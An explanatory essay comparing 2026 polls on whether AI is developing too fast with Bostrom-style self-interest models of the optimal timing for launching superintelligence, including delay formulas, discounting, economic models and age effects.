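# Public opinion on the pace of AI compared with what self-interest models of AI timing predict

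## Why people alive today might be expected to want AI sooner

Timing models calculate when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. They weigh the chance that the launch kills everyone against the deaths and lost benefits that come with waiting. If only the interests of people now alive count, the answer is often to launch early, because a success could lengthen their lives enormously. In the simplest such calculation, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a launch raises the average living person's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. But in a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, based at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said it is developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think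 AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

A poll records a stated preference, which is what people say they want, while a timing model estimates a prudential interest, which is what is best for a person's own life whether or not that person prefers it. A smoker, for example, can have a prudential interest in quitting and a firm stated preference for carrying on. The gap between the poll and the model therefore doesn't show on its own that the public is confused or that the model is wrong. It is still odd, because most people care a good deal about staying alive, and there is an argument that faster AI development would help them do so.

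There is also a looser fit between the subjects than the bare figures suggest. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States in general, and many respondents probably had nearer things in mind than superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who appears in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern. (He did also bring up *Terminator*.)

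### Whose lives go into the sum

People who hold a person-affecting view judge a choice by how it affects those who exist now, and give no weight to whether more people come to exist. People who hold an impersonal view also count possible future people, so they consider human extinction a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* gives the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the person-affecting view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

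*A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives the example of a donor with $4,500. Given to the Against Malaria Foundation, the money saves one child, who lives another 70 good years. Given to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it raises the chance that humanity survives the coming century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival would mean a hundred quadrillion (10¹⁷) future lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds ten lives on average, or 700 years, compared with 70 years for saving the child. A donor who simply adds up all the good years should therefore choose the Nuclear Threat Initiative and let the child die. Defenders of person-affecting views reply that the child exists, while nearly all of those future people do not exist and never need to. Thornley goes on to argue against person-affecting views, but the example shows why they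 attract people.

The same split determines how bad a failed launch of superintelligence would be. On the person-affecting view, the loss is the remaining years of the eight billion or so people alive, all of whom would have died eventually anyway. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes every life that would have followed. Writing about technology in general, Bostrom (2003) argued that someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by a single percentage point. (Existential risk is the danger that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.) Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of caution would lose very little on that scale. A person-affecting utilitarian cannot accept such long delays, because living people must survive long enough to benefit,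 and some die of old age with every year of waiting. Bostrom concluded that such a person should stress the speed of technological development, and the 2026 paper largely puts numbers on that argument.

A person-affecting view counts the interests of everyone alive, including strangers, so it differs from selfishness, though discussions of the paper sometimes conflate the two. A timing model can still be used to study self-interest because its basic form gives every living person the same life expectancy, so whatever is best for one of them is best for all. That stops being true once the model includes people of different ages, because an 80-year-old has less time to wait than a 20-year-old.

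### Surgery and Russian roulette

Some opponents of rapid AI development have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because anyone can refuse to play roulette and walk away unharmed, whereas everyone now living will die unless medicine changes drastically. About 170,000 people die every day.

Bostrom instead compares the decision to launch AI to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of sudden death. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value distant years, how much better life would be after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available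 soon. The more skilful surgeon stands for AI safety research. Waiting may lower the catastrophe probability, the chance that a launch kills everyone, but people keep dying in the meantime. One can derive a formula for the optimal delay from the rate at which this probability falls and the rate at which people die.

The comparison with bypass surgery suits some people much better than others. A heart patient with months to live has little to lose, but a healthy 25-year-old is more like someone with a slow condition, who can wait while surgeons gain experience. A failed bypass also kills only one patient, who agreed to the operation, whereas a failed AI launch kills everybody, including people who would have refused. In a person-affecting sum this difference doesn't matter, since the total of lost years is the same whether people die one by one or together, but many readers think it should.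 Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

### Launch now or never

The simplest calculation leaves out waiting altogether. There are two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they die at once with probability *p*, and otherwise have 1,400 years left on average. Launching gives the higher life expectancy if

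(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The estimate of 40 years left is rough. Bostrom rounds the difference between world life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and the median age, a little over 30. The exact figure has little effect on the limit, which would still be above 96% with 50 years left.

The figure of 1,400 years comes from Bostrom's assumption that, after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would permanently hold people's mortality hazard, or yearly chance of dying, at the level of youth. For healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, that hazard is between about 0.05% and 0.08%, and most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents. Normally the hazard climbs steeply with age. If it instead stays constant at *m*, remaining life expectancy is 1/*m*, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. A hazard of about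 0.07% a year gives 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

This figure is an average over very unequal lives. If the risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,400 a year, half of all people would die within about 970 years, while a few would live for many thousands. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and because it ignores stranger possibilities such as copying a mind onto a computer. That is fair if success with superintelligence would end ageing, but a sceptical reader will want to change that assumption first.

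Bostrom tries a much smaller benefit too. Suppose that a success adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40. The limit drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. One can also allow for life being better afterwards as well as longer. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year before and after, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the mortality hazards, launching wins when

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Bostrom gives these limits:

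| Life expectancy after a success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In this calculation, the acceptable risk depends only on the ratio between average remaining life with successful AI and without it, and even a modest ratio can justify alarming risks. If success lengthened the average remaining life from 40 years to about 44 and a half, that would make up for a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Dismissing 1,400 years as a fantasy is therefore not enough to answer the argument, because even someone who expects only a few good new drugs would get a risk limit that most people would find shockingly high.

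Someone who accepts the method can still oppose a launch if they think catastrophe is likely enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI, regard it as almost certain. If *p* is 99%, the same reasoning implies, on life expectancy alone, that superintelligence should not be launched now.

The 97% figure is the risk at which both options give the same average number of years of life. It does not mean that people ought to accept that risk. Just below that point, the choice is between 40 years and a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42. The gamble is two years better on average, but it carries a 97% chance that everyone dies. Preferring it requires valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first, an assumption Bostrom drops in later versions of the model.

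The sum also compares having AI with never having it, which is not the choice most critics of the pace of AI have in mind. A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not said that it should stop for ever. It is easy to show that a technology that might cure ageing is better than no such technology, but harder to show that having it now is better than having it in fifteen years, when it is safer. Even when the models include the option of waiting, however, the best delay for living people is often a few years or less, so the puzzle remains. Bostrom was not the first to find that self-interest favours taking more risk in this kind of model. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, reported with some surprise that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

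### From interests to opinions

In replies to readers of the web version, Bostrom said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might be one component of a more complicated moral view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which all the moral theories that a person takes seriously hold seats. He makes no policy recommendation in the paper. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and Bostrom lists many ways in which trying to change the date could backfire, for instance by driving the work into secret or military programmes. The closest thing to advice is the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI (AI that roughly matches humans at mental work) and then being ready to pause briefly before using it at full scale.

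From the model, Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If opinion followed self-interest, we would expect impatience especially among the old. But YouGov (2026) found that majorities in every age group said AI is advancing too quickly.

Bostrom anticipated that people's interests may not show up in what they say, and a footnote in the paper lists possible reasons. People may hold different beliefs about how risky AGI is or how good life after it would be, care about a grandchild or future generations, misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Bostrom gives no evidence there on how much any of these reasons matters. Surveys make it possible to test some of them, along with others the footnote does not mention.

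Four explanations have enough evidence to be worth examining. Many people may not believe that AI's effects will be nearly as large as the model assumes, and so see little reason to hurry. Others may believe the benefits are possible but doubt that the companies and governments in charge would share them with ordinary people. Some may be unwilling to risk the years they already expect to live for a chance at many more. And some may care about what happens to their grandchildren or to humanity as a whole after they die, which a calculation based only on their own remaining years cannot capture.

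## What the timing model predicts, and for whom

Bostrom's next model replaces the choice between launching and never launching with a choice of launch date. In the model, the best time to launch is when the safety gained by waiting a little longer no longer makes up for the chance of dying in the meantime.

### The delay formula

Before launch, a person has a constant mortality hazard *m*₀. A successful launch lowers it to *m*₁ = 1/1,400 a year. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and safety work cuts that risk by a fraction *g* every year. If *g* is 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and to 16.2% after two. In continuous time the rate of decline is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), or about 0.105 when *g* is 10%, and the risk at time *t* is

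*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*).

Someone who faces a launch at time *t* can expect some ordinary life first. Because they may die before the launch, this comes to (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ years on average. With probability e^(−*m*₀*t*) they are still alive at time *t*. The launch then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*(*t*), and a success gives them another 1/*m*₁ years. Their life expectancy is therefore

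*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

This is at its highest where its slope is zero. Differentiating and tidying up gives

*r p*(*t*) + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*(*t*)).

The left side is the gain from waiting a little longer. Nearly all of it comes from the fall in the probability of catastrophe, and the small term *m*₁ represents the ordinary life people enjoy in the meantime. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait, multiplied by 1 − *p*(*t*) because a person who dies just before a launch that would have killed them anyway loses almost nothing.

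Solving for the risk, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

and the time it takes to get there is the optimal delay,

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If this comes out negative, the risk is already below *p*\* and the optimal delay is zero.

Long delays are optimal only when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, or when the starting risk is very high. For a person with 40 years left to live and a starting risk of 50%, the optimal delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. The delay drops to 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because most of the risk is soon gone. It drops to zero if the risk falls by just 1% a year, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

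Damon Binder's 2021 model has the same structure, but its goal is the survival of humanity. It replaces a person's yearly chance of dying with the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from a cause other than AI, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. If that chance is 0.1% and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1%. For someone with 40 years left, whose yearly chance of dying is 2.5%, the figure is 19%. The mathematics is nearly the same in both calculations, so almost all of the disagreement comes from whether the loss is one person's death or humanity's extinction.

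### Three people with different amounts of time left

Bostrom works out the delay for an average person with 40 years left. The same formula covers other people if *m*₀ changes. Someone with ten years left might be in their late seventies, or much younger and seriously ill, and someone with 60 years left is probably in their early twenties. With safety progress of 10% a year, the results are:

| Average years left | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk today is 20% | Wait if the risk today is 50% |
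|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | About 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | About 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | About 4 years | 12.7 years |

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. The person with ten years left has roughly a 10% chance of dying during that year, so waiting is a bad choice for them. For the person with 60 years left, that chance is less than 2%.

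Assuming a constant hazard of death is crude for old people. It implies that a 78-year-old with a life expectancy of ten more years will still have ten more at 88. But mortality rises exponentially with age, as Coey (2026) points out, so the 78-year-old's chance of dying this year is well below one in ten.

The assumption distorts the answer even more for the young, because it wrongly implies that a 22-year-old with 60 years left has a one-in-60 chance of dying this year. If they are healthy and live in a rich country, their annual risk of dying is already about as low as the one Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. In terms of survival, they lose almost nothing by waiting until that risk starts to climb.

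The balancing condition still works when the hazard changes over time, as long as *m*₀ stands for the hazard at the moment of launch. Suppose that the hazard doubles every ten years, which is a little slower than it does in real adults, and that it starts from whatever level gives the same average number of years left. The waits become much longer:

| Average years left | Wait if the risk today is 20% | Wait if the risk today is 50% |
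|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | About 2½ years |
| 40 | About 12 years | About 18 years |
| 60 | About 22 years | About 27 years |

World death figures also suggest that the constant hazard of one in 40 a year is too high. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's population, and the constant hazard implies more than three times as many. With the real death rate in the formula, the highest risk at which living people as a group should want an immediate launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Bostrom advises readers of the web version not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the ranking by age stays the same. But the impression that self-interest always favours a quick launch depends a good deal on the constant hazard, at least when length of life is all that matters.

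### What this means for polls

A majority in favor of slower AI can be consistent with the model. In the constant-hazard version, a person with 40 years left who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% should want to wait nearly a decade, and the rising-hazard version gives a longer wait. To show a conflict, a pollster would have to ask about risk as well as pace, and find that people want delay even though they think the risk is low, or that they want a far longer delay than their own risk estimates justify.

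The best time to launch also depends on beliefs about progress in safety and medicine. Someone who thinks safety researchers are making no progress has nothing to gain by waiting, and again faces the launch-or-never choice. People who expect ordinary medicine to slow ageing soon should be more willing to wait. Bostrom gives the example of medicine cutting the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see it.

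The model predicts differences between people more sharply. Among people who give the same estimate of the risk, those with fewer years left to live should want more speed. Different estimates can reverse this order. A person with ten years left who puts the risk at 50% should want to wait a few months, while a person with 60 years left who puts it at 10% should, on the constant-hazard formula, want a launch today. A poll could therefore find older people more cautious without contradicting the model, if they think AI is more dangerous than younger people do. A proper test would compare old and young respondents who give the same estimate of the risk.

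The model makes the same prediction for sick people as for old people, because its formula depends on the chance of dying soon rather than on age. Illness is therefore useful for separating self-interest from other effects of age. A 40-year-old with a dangerous heart condition may be as likely to die soon as someone much older, but doesn't share their upbringing, politics or habits with technology. If impatience comes from self-interest, it should appear among seriously ill people of every age.

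Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the youth of their populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years across people of all ages is smaller but still exists. Poor people also stand to gain more if success makes everyone rich, and how much that matters depends on how the model values time.

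### Discounting and a better life

So far, a year of life in the thirtieth century has counted as much as next year, but many people care less about later years. Economists call this pure time preference, and Bostrom uses a discount rate only to represent it. A rate of 3% makes each year worth about 3% less than the one before it. The chance of dying before those years come is already included in the hazard.

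Discounting future years reduces the gain from a longer life. At a 3% discount rate, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the person's current remaining life, compared with 35 times as much without discounting. In the launch-or-never calculation, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%.

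Discounting the future at a rate ρ changes *m*₀ + *r* to *m*₀ + ρ + *r* in the timing calculation and leaves everything else the same. For the person with 40 years left, this raises the optimal delay from about 8 months to 2.6 years at a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years at 50%. Under this model, people who care mostly about the near future should therefore favor a longer delay.

Discounting lengthens the delay when success only extends life, but shortens it when success also makes life much better, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. At the same 3% discount rate, if years after a success are twice as good as years now, the delay falls to 6.7 years at a starting risk of 50% and disappears at 20%. If they are ten times as good, the delay at 50% falls to 4.1 years. Without discounting it would still be about 9 years, because 1,400 years of life already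 outweigh everything else and higher quality adds little to the comparison.

This effect has a limit. With 3% discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, an immediate launch is best for the person with 40 years left only if the risk is below about 34%, no matter how good life after a success might be. Above that, a short wait raises their chance of reaching that life.

The prediction about the poor depends partly on whether people discount the future. If they don't, a larger gain in living standards changes the optimal delay by only a few months, and poor people should want more speed mainly because they tend to die sooner. If they do, a person whose life would become ten times as good should accept a launch more than two years earlier than someone whose life would become twice as good. The prediction about old people is better to test because it doesn't depend on discounting.

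The prospect of a better life also shortens the wait for young people. If the risk of death rises with age and the starting risk from AI is 20%, the person with 60 years left would wait about 22 years if they cared only about longevity. If life after a success is twice as good and they discount at 3%, the wait falls to about five years. Young people therefore have a self-interested reason to hurry, but it depends on how good life would become and hardly at all on avoiding death. A young person who likes their life as it is, or doubts that AI would improve it, has little reason to rush.

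Extinction risk may affect how patient people are. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model that separates the risk of human extinction from the risk of individual death. In the model, people who face possible extinction become more impatient. Having children can partly or fully offset the prospect of one's own death, but not the prospect of everyone's. If that is right, people who fear AI most would also discount the future most. In Bostrom's model, this should make them want a later launch if they expect success to bring only a longer life, and an earlier one if they expect a far better life.

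Bostrom also considers a prioritarian rule, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. This rule shortens the best delay for society as a whole, because the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch. But it concerns what a fair planner should do, and does not change which answer serves a particular respondent's interests.

### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

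The formula assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone uses it at full scale, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with safety work. A more detailed version of the model therefore has two stages, the time until AGI is ready and a deliberate pause after that.

In this version, the risk falls at a moderate 5% or 10% a year before AGI. Once AGI is ready, it falls at 70% a year for about three and a half months, then at 25% a year for a year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on. The first 15 or 16 months of the pause would cut the remaining risk almost in half. The calculations also assume 3% discounting, a life twice as good after success, and moderate risk aversion.

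Suppose AGI is five years away and safety progress until then is 5% a year. The best pause is about nine months if the catastrophe probability today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Many of the results are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. They are best read as a recommendation to end the pause when safety progress slows.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the first stage too. In the same example, with a risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Nobody can reach AGI immediately, but the result shows that shortening the first stage helps at these risk levels. With a risk of 80%, hurrying brings no benefit, and the best plan is to let AGI arrive on schedule and then pause for 2.2 years.

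A general slowdown now would allow years of moderate safety progress, while a pause just before the most powerful systems go into wide use would allow months of rapid progress. A person who follows the model might tell a pollster that AI is moving too slowly and still support that later pause, a combination of views that standard questions about pace don't capture.

The result assumes that safety progress will surge once AGI exists and that somebody will actually pause to use it, and many people doubt both. Bostrom assumed the 70% and 25% rates of progress rather than measuring them. If the risk is 50% today, safety improves by 10% a year before AGI, and AGI is due in five years, then the best launch date when a pause is possible is about a year before AGI would have arrived by default. If no one will pause, AGI goes into use as soon as it is ready, the surge never happens, and the best date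 is 8.4 years from now. In this example, someone who expects a pause should want to speed AGI up, while someone with the same fear of death who expects companies to race through the final stage has a selfish reason to want slower development today, enough to delay AGI by more than three years.

In another version of the model, the risk is unknown and researchers run safety tests during the pause. Bostrom finds that the best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. Depending on the scenario, testing changes the average wait by up to about two years in either direction. Someone who wants AI to go as fast as the tests allow has a coherent position, but it is hard to say whether they should answer "too fast" or "too slowly".

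### Higher incomes or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He starts from the fact that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer. The best time to stop is when it reaches ten, because 10% growth divided by 1% risk is ten.

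The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income brings the same increase in well-being (economists call this logarithmic utility), people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off faster, with a standard curvature of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the average American should not use the AI under either assumption.

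A second version of the model has a single risk of extinction at the start, as in Bostrom's calculations, and allows AI to lengthen lives. With the curvature of 2, Jones finds that people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to about 7%, because there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit a person. But if AI also halves mortality, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk for growth of 10% rises to 29%. Jones writes that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so longer lives can directly make up for a higher risk of extinction.

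Much of the case for taking large risks thus comes from longevity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports this with a model in which a planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth, if extra consumption loses value faster than under logarithmic utility. People who expect AI to bring cheaper goods and higher incomes, but not a cure for ageing, would therefore be acting in their own interest if they asked for caution.

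Jones's model distinguishes people by how rich they are, but not by age. With the curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, people should go ahead only if they value a year of life at less than five years' consumption. The average American values it at six years' consumption and should refuse. By the same formula, someone who lives on half the average values it at 2.5 years of their own consumption and should accept. This agrees with Bostrom's prediction about the poor without assuming anything about ageing.

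Jones notes that the model leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model so that society can pause first. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code and showed that a pause is best for some settings.

### Work and the age of the worker

Models of the labour market give a different prediction about age. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) asks how quickly an economy should automate routine work when some of the displaced workers are old. Older workers are less likely to finish retraining (in the model, they do so at 60% of the rate of younger workers) and more likely to give up looking for work. Fast automation makes this worse because many people need retraining at once, and the queue discourages those already close to leaving the labour force.

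The best speed is therefore lower when the displaced workers are older. In Levy Yeyati's example, it is about a third lower if 35% of them are young than if 75% are. A related paper, *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), finds that the best speed for society is below the speed the market would produce, because firms ignore the harm they do to workers waiting to retrain and to people who never work again. These results concern the spread of AI through workplaces, not the launch of superintelligence, and the calculation leaves out medical benefits. They also describe what a planner who looks after everyone would choose, though an older worker might understandably agree.

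So far, AI has not hit older workers first. Levy Yeyati cites US evidence that the unemployment gap between people under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 has widened by about 0.6 percentage points since generative AI began to spread. Younger workers may lose jobs sooner but find new ones more easily, while an older worker who loses a job later may never work again.

Retired people have no job to lose, and those with savings may gain from automation. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages but benefits people who already own capital. The current generation of savers gains, while later generations, who depend more on wages, end up worse off. Imas thinks the conditions for negative growth are unlikely to hold, but savers can gain and wage earners can lose even if the economy doesn't shrink.

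Workers in their late fifties, such as Ron Theusch, the 58-year-old truck driver who worried about his job, should therefore want slower AI for economic reasons and faster AI for the chance of a longer life. For a retired 75-year-old with savings, both motives favour faster AI. If self-interest shaped opinion, support for faster AI should rise noticeably after retirement, especially among people with savings or in poor health.

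## What polls in the United States, Britain and elsewhere find

In at least six national polls in 2026, pollsters asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast, and each time at least half said it was. Majorities also favor caution when asked to choose between speed and safety, and when asked about superintelligence. The size of the majority depends on which other answers the pollster offers, and voters rank AI low among the issues they care about.

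### Too fast, too slow or about right

AP-NORC's figure of 64% comes from interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, as Labow reports. The pollster drew them from a probability panel, whose members are recruited from a random sample of households. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February. YouGov got 65% in a poll for The Economist at the end of May. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, puts that poll's sample at 1,604 adult citizens. They came from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer, so it is reassuring that the result matches those from random samples. In January, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten registered voters thought "the use of" AI was moving too quickly.

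| Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The polls differ more in the columns on the right than in the column for "too fast". In Pew's survey 16% said they were not sure, and about 12% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three answers, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC and Fox News polls chose one. Some people without a view apparently pick "about right" or "too slow" when they have to choose. Leaving out the unsure raises "too fast" to 75% in Pew's survey but keeps it at 65% in AP-NORC's, so the close match between the two is partly coincidence.

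Small changes in wording also matter. On 9–11 May, three weeks before its 65% result, YouGov asked a similar question and found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. Fox News asked about the use of AI rather than its development, and people can be tired of chatbots in every app without having an opinion about AI research.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, 51% said AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The question measures surprise, though reports sometimes treat it as another pace question. An enthusiast for AI could easily be among the 51%.

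### Speed against safety

The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 has the wording closest to the choice in a timing model. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to move quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports a sample of 2,123 adults.

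This question at least includes a downside of waiting. But "get it right" sounds good whatever the subject, and "mistakes" could mean anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to the end of the world. The question also had no middle option.

Other pollsters who offered two options got much the same split. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose a careful approach and two in ten chose rapid progress. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll of 1,002 voters in May 2026, 80% put protecting the public interest first and 19% put promoting innovation first. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed the development of AI capabilities, according to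 *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

These results are about 15 points higher than those for "too fast". People who think the pace is about right probably explain most of the difference, because they have to choose another answer when that one isn't offered. If six in ten of AP-NORC's "about right" group sided with caution, the total would be 80%. So the larger figure doesn't show that another 15% of the public wants AI to slow down. Many of them may be happy with the current pace and just prefer that AI be developed carefully.

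### Questions about superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, had the research firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The interviewers described the kinds of AI they were asking about, which few polls do. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "expert-level AI" as AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursues complex goals by itself. "Superhuman AI" far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental work and can design better AI systems.

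On superhuman AI, the institute classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in". That group combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with about another third of respondents, who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 56% were not bought in. Public Citizen reports that 17% wanted expert-level AI never to exist, compared with the 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

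The descriptions were not entirely neutral. They included critics' warnings of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI and the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But they were not one-sided, because they also included supporters' expectations of enormous benefits.

A later poll with a simpler question found an even larger majority. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Respondents saw a single statement with no argument against it, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

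Neither pollster said what level of risk would count as safe, and the comparison with timing models depends on that level. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, it would take about 28 years to reach 1% and about 50 to reach 0.1%. The best wait for a person with 40 years left was between eight months and 12 years. People who mean "proven safe" literally are asking for a much longer delay than their own survival would justify, unless they expect safety research to go very well. If the risk fell by 90% a year, for example, it would reach 1% in 16 months. Taken at face value, these answers are harder to reconcile with self-interest than the answer that AI is moving "too fast".

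### Outside the United States

British results look similar, but the questions differed. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, reports in *2025 Poll Results* (2025) that 73% of Britons in a YouGov poll favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". The phrase could mean stopping development altogether or only slowing it, and some respondents may have supported one but not the other. The headline of Perrigo's (2025) TIME article, *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, reflects the stronger reading.

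Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on YouGov interviews with 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, finds that the public is worried about AI and wants it under control. Much of the worry is about work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects and that six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. These findings don't show how fast Britons want AI to develop, though it would be surprising if people this worried wanted it to speed up.

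In Australia, Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) asked about rules for AI rather than its pace. Given a choice between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones, more than in the foundation's previous survey. But when Minderoo also offered a balanced approach that would keep people safe and allow innovation, that answer was the most popular.

The longest comparison for Europe comes from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, which looked at surveys from 2017 to 2023. Agreement that AI needs careful management grew over those years in both Europe and the United States. Almost anyone can agree with that, including people who want superintelligence as soon as it can be developed carefully.

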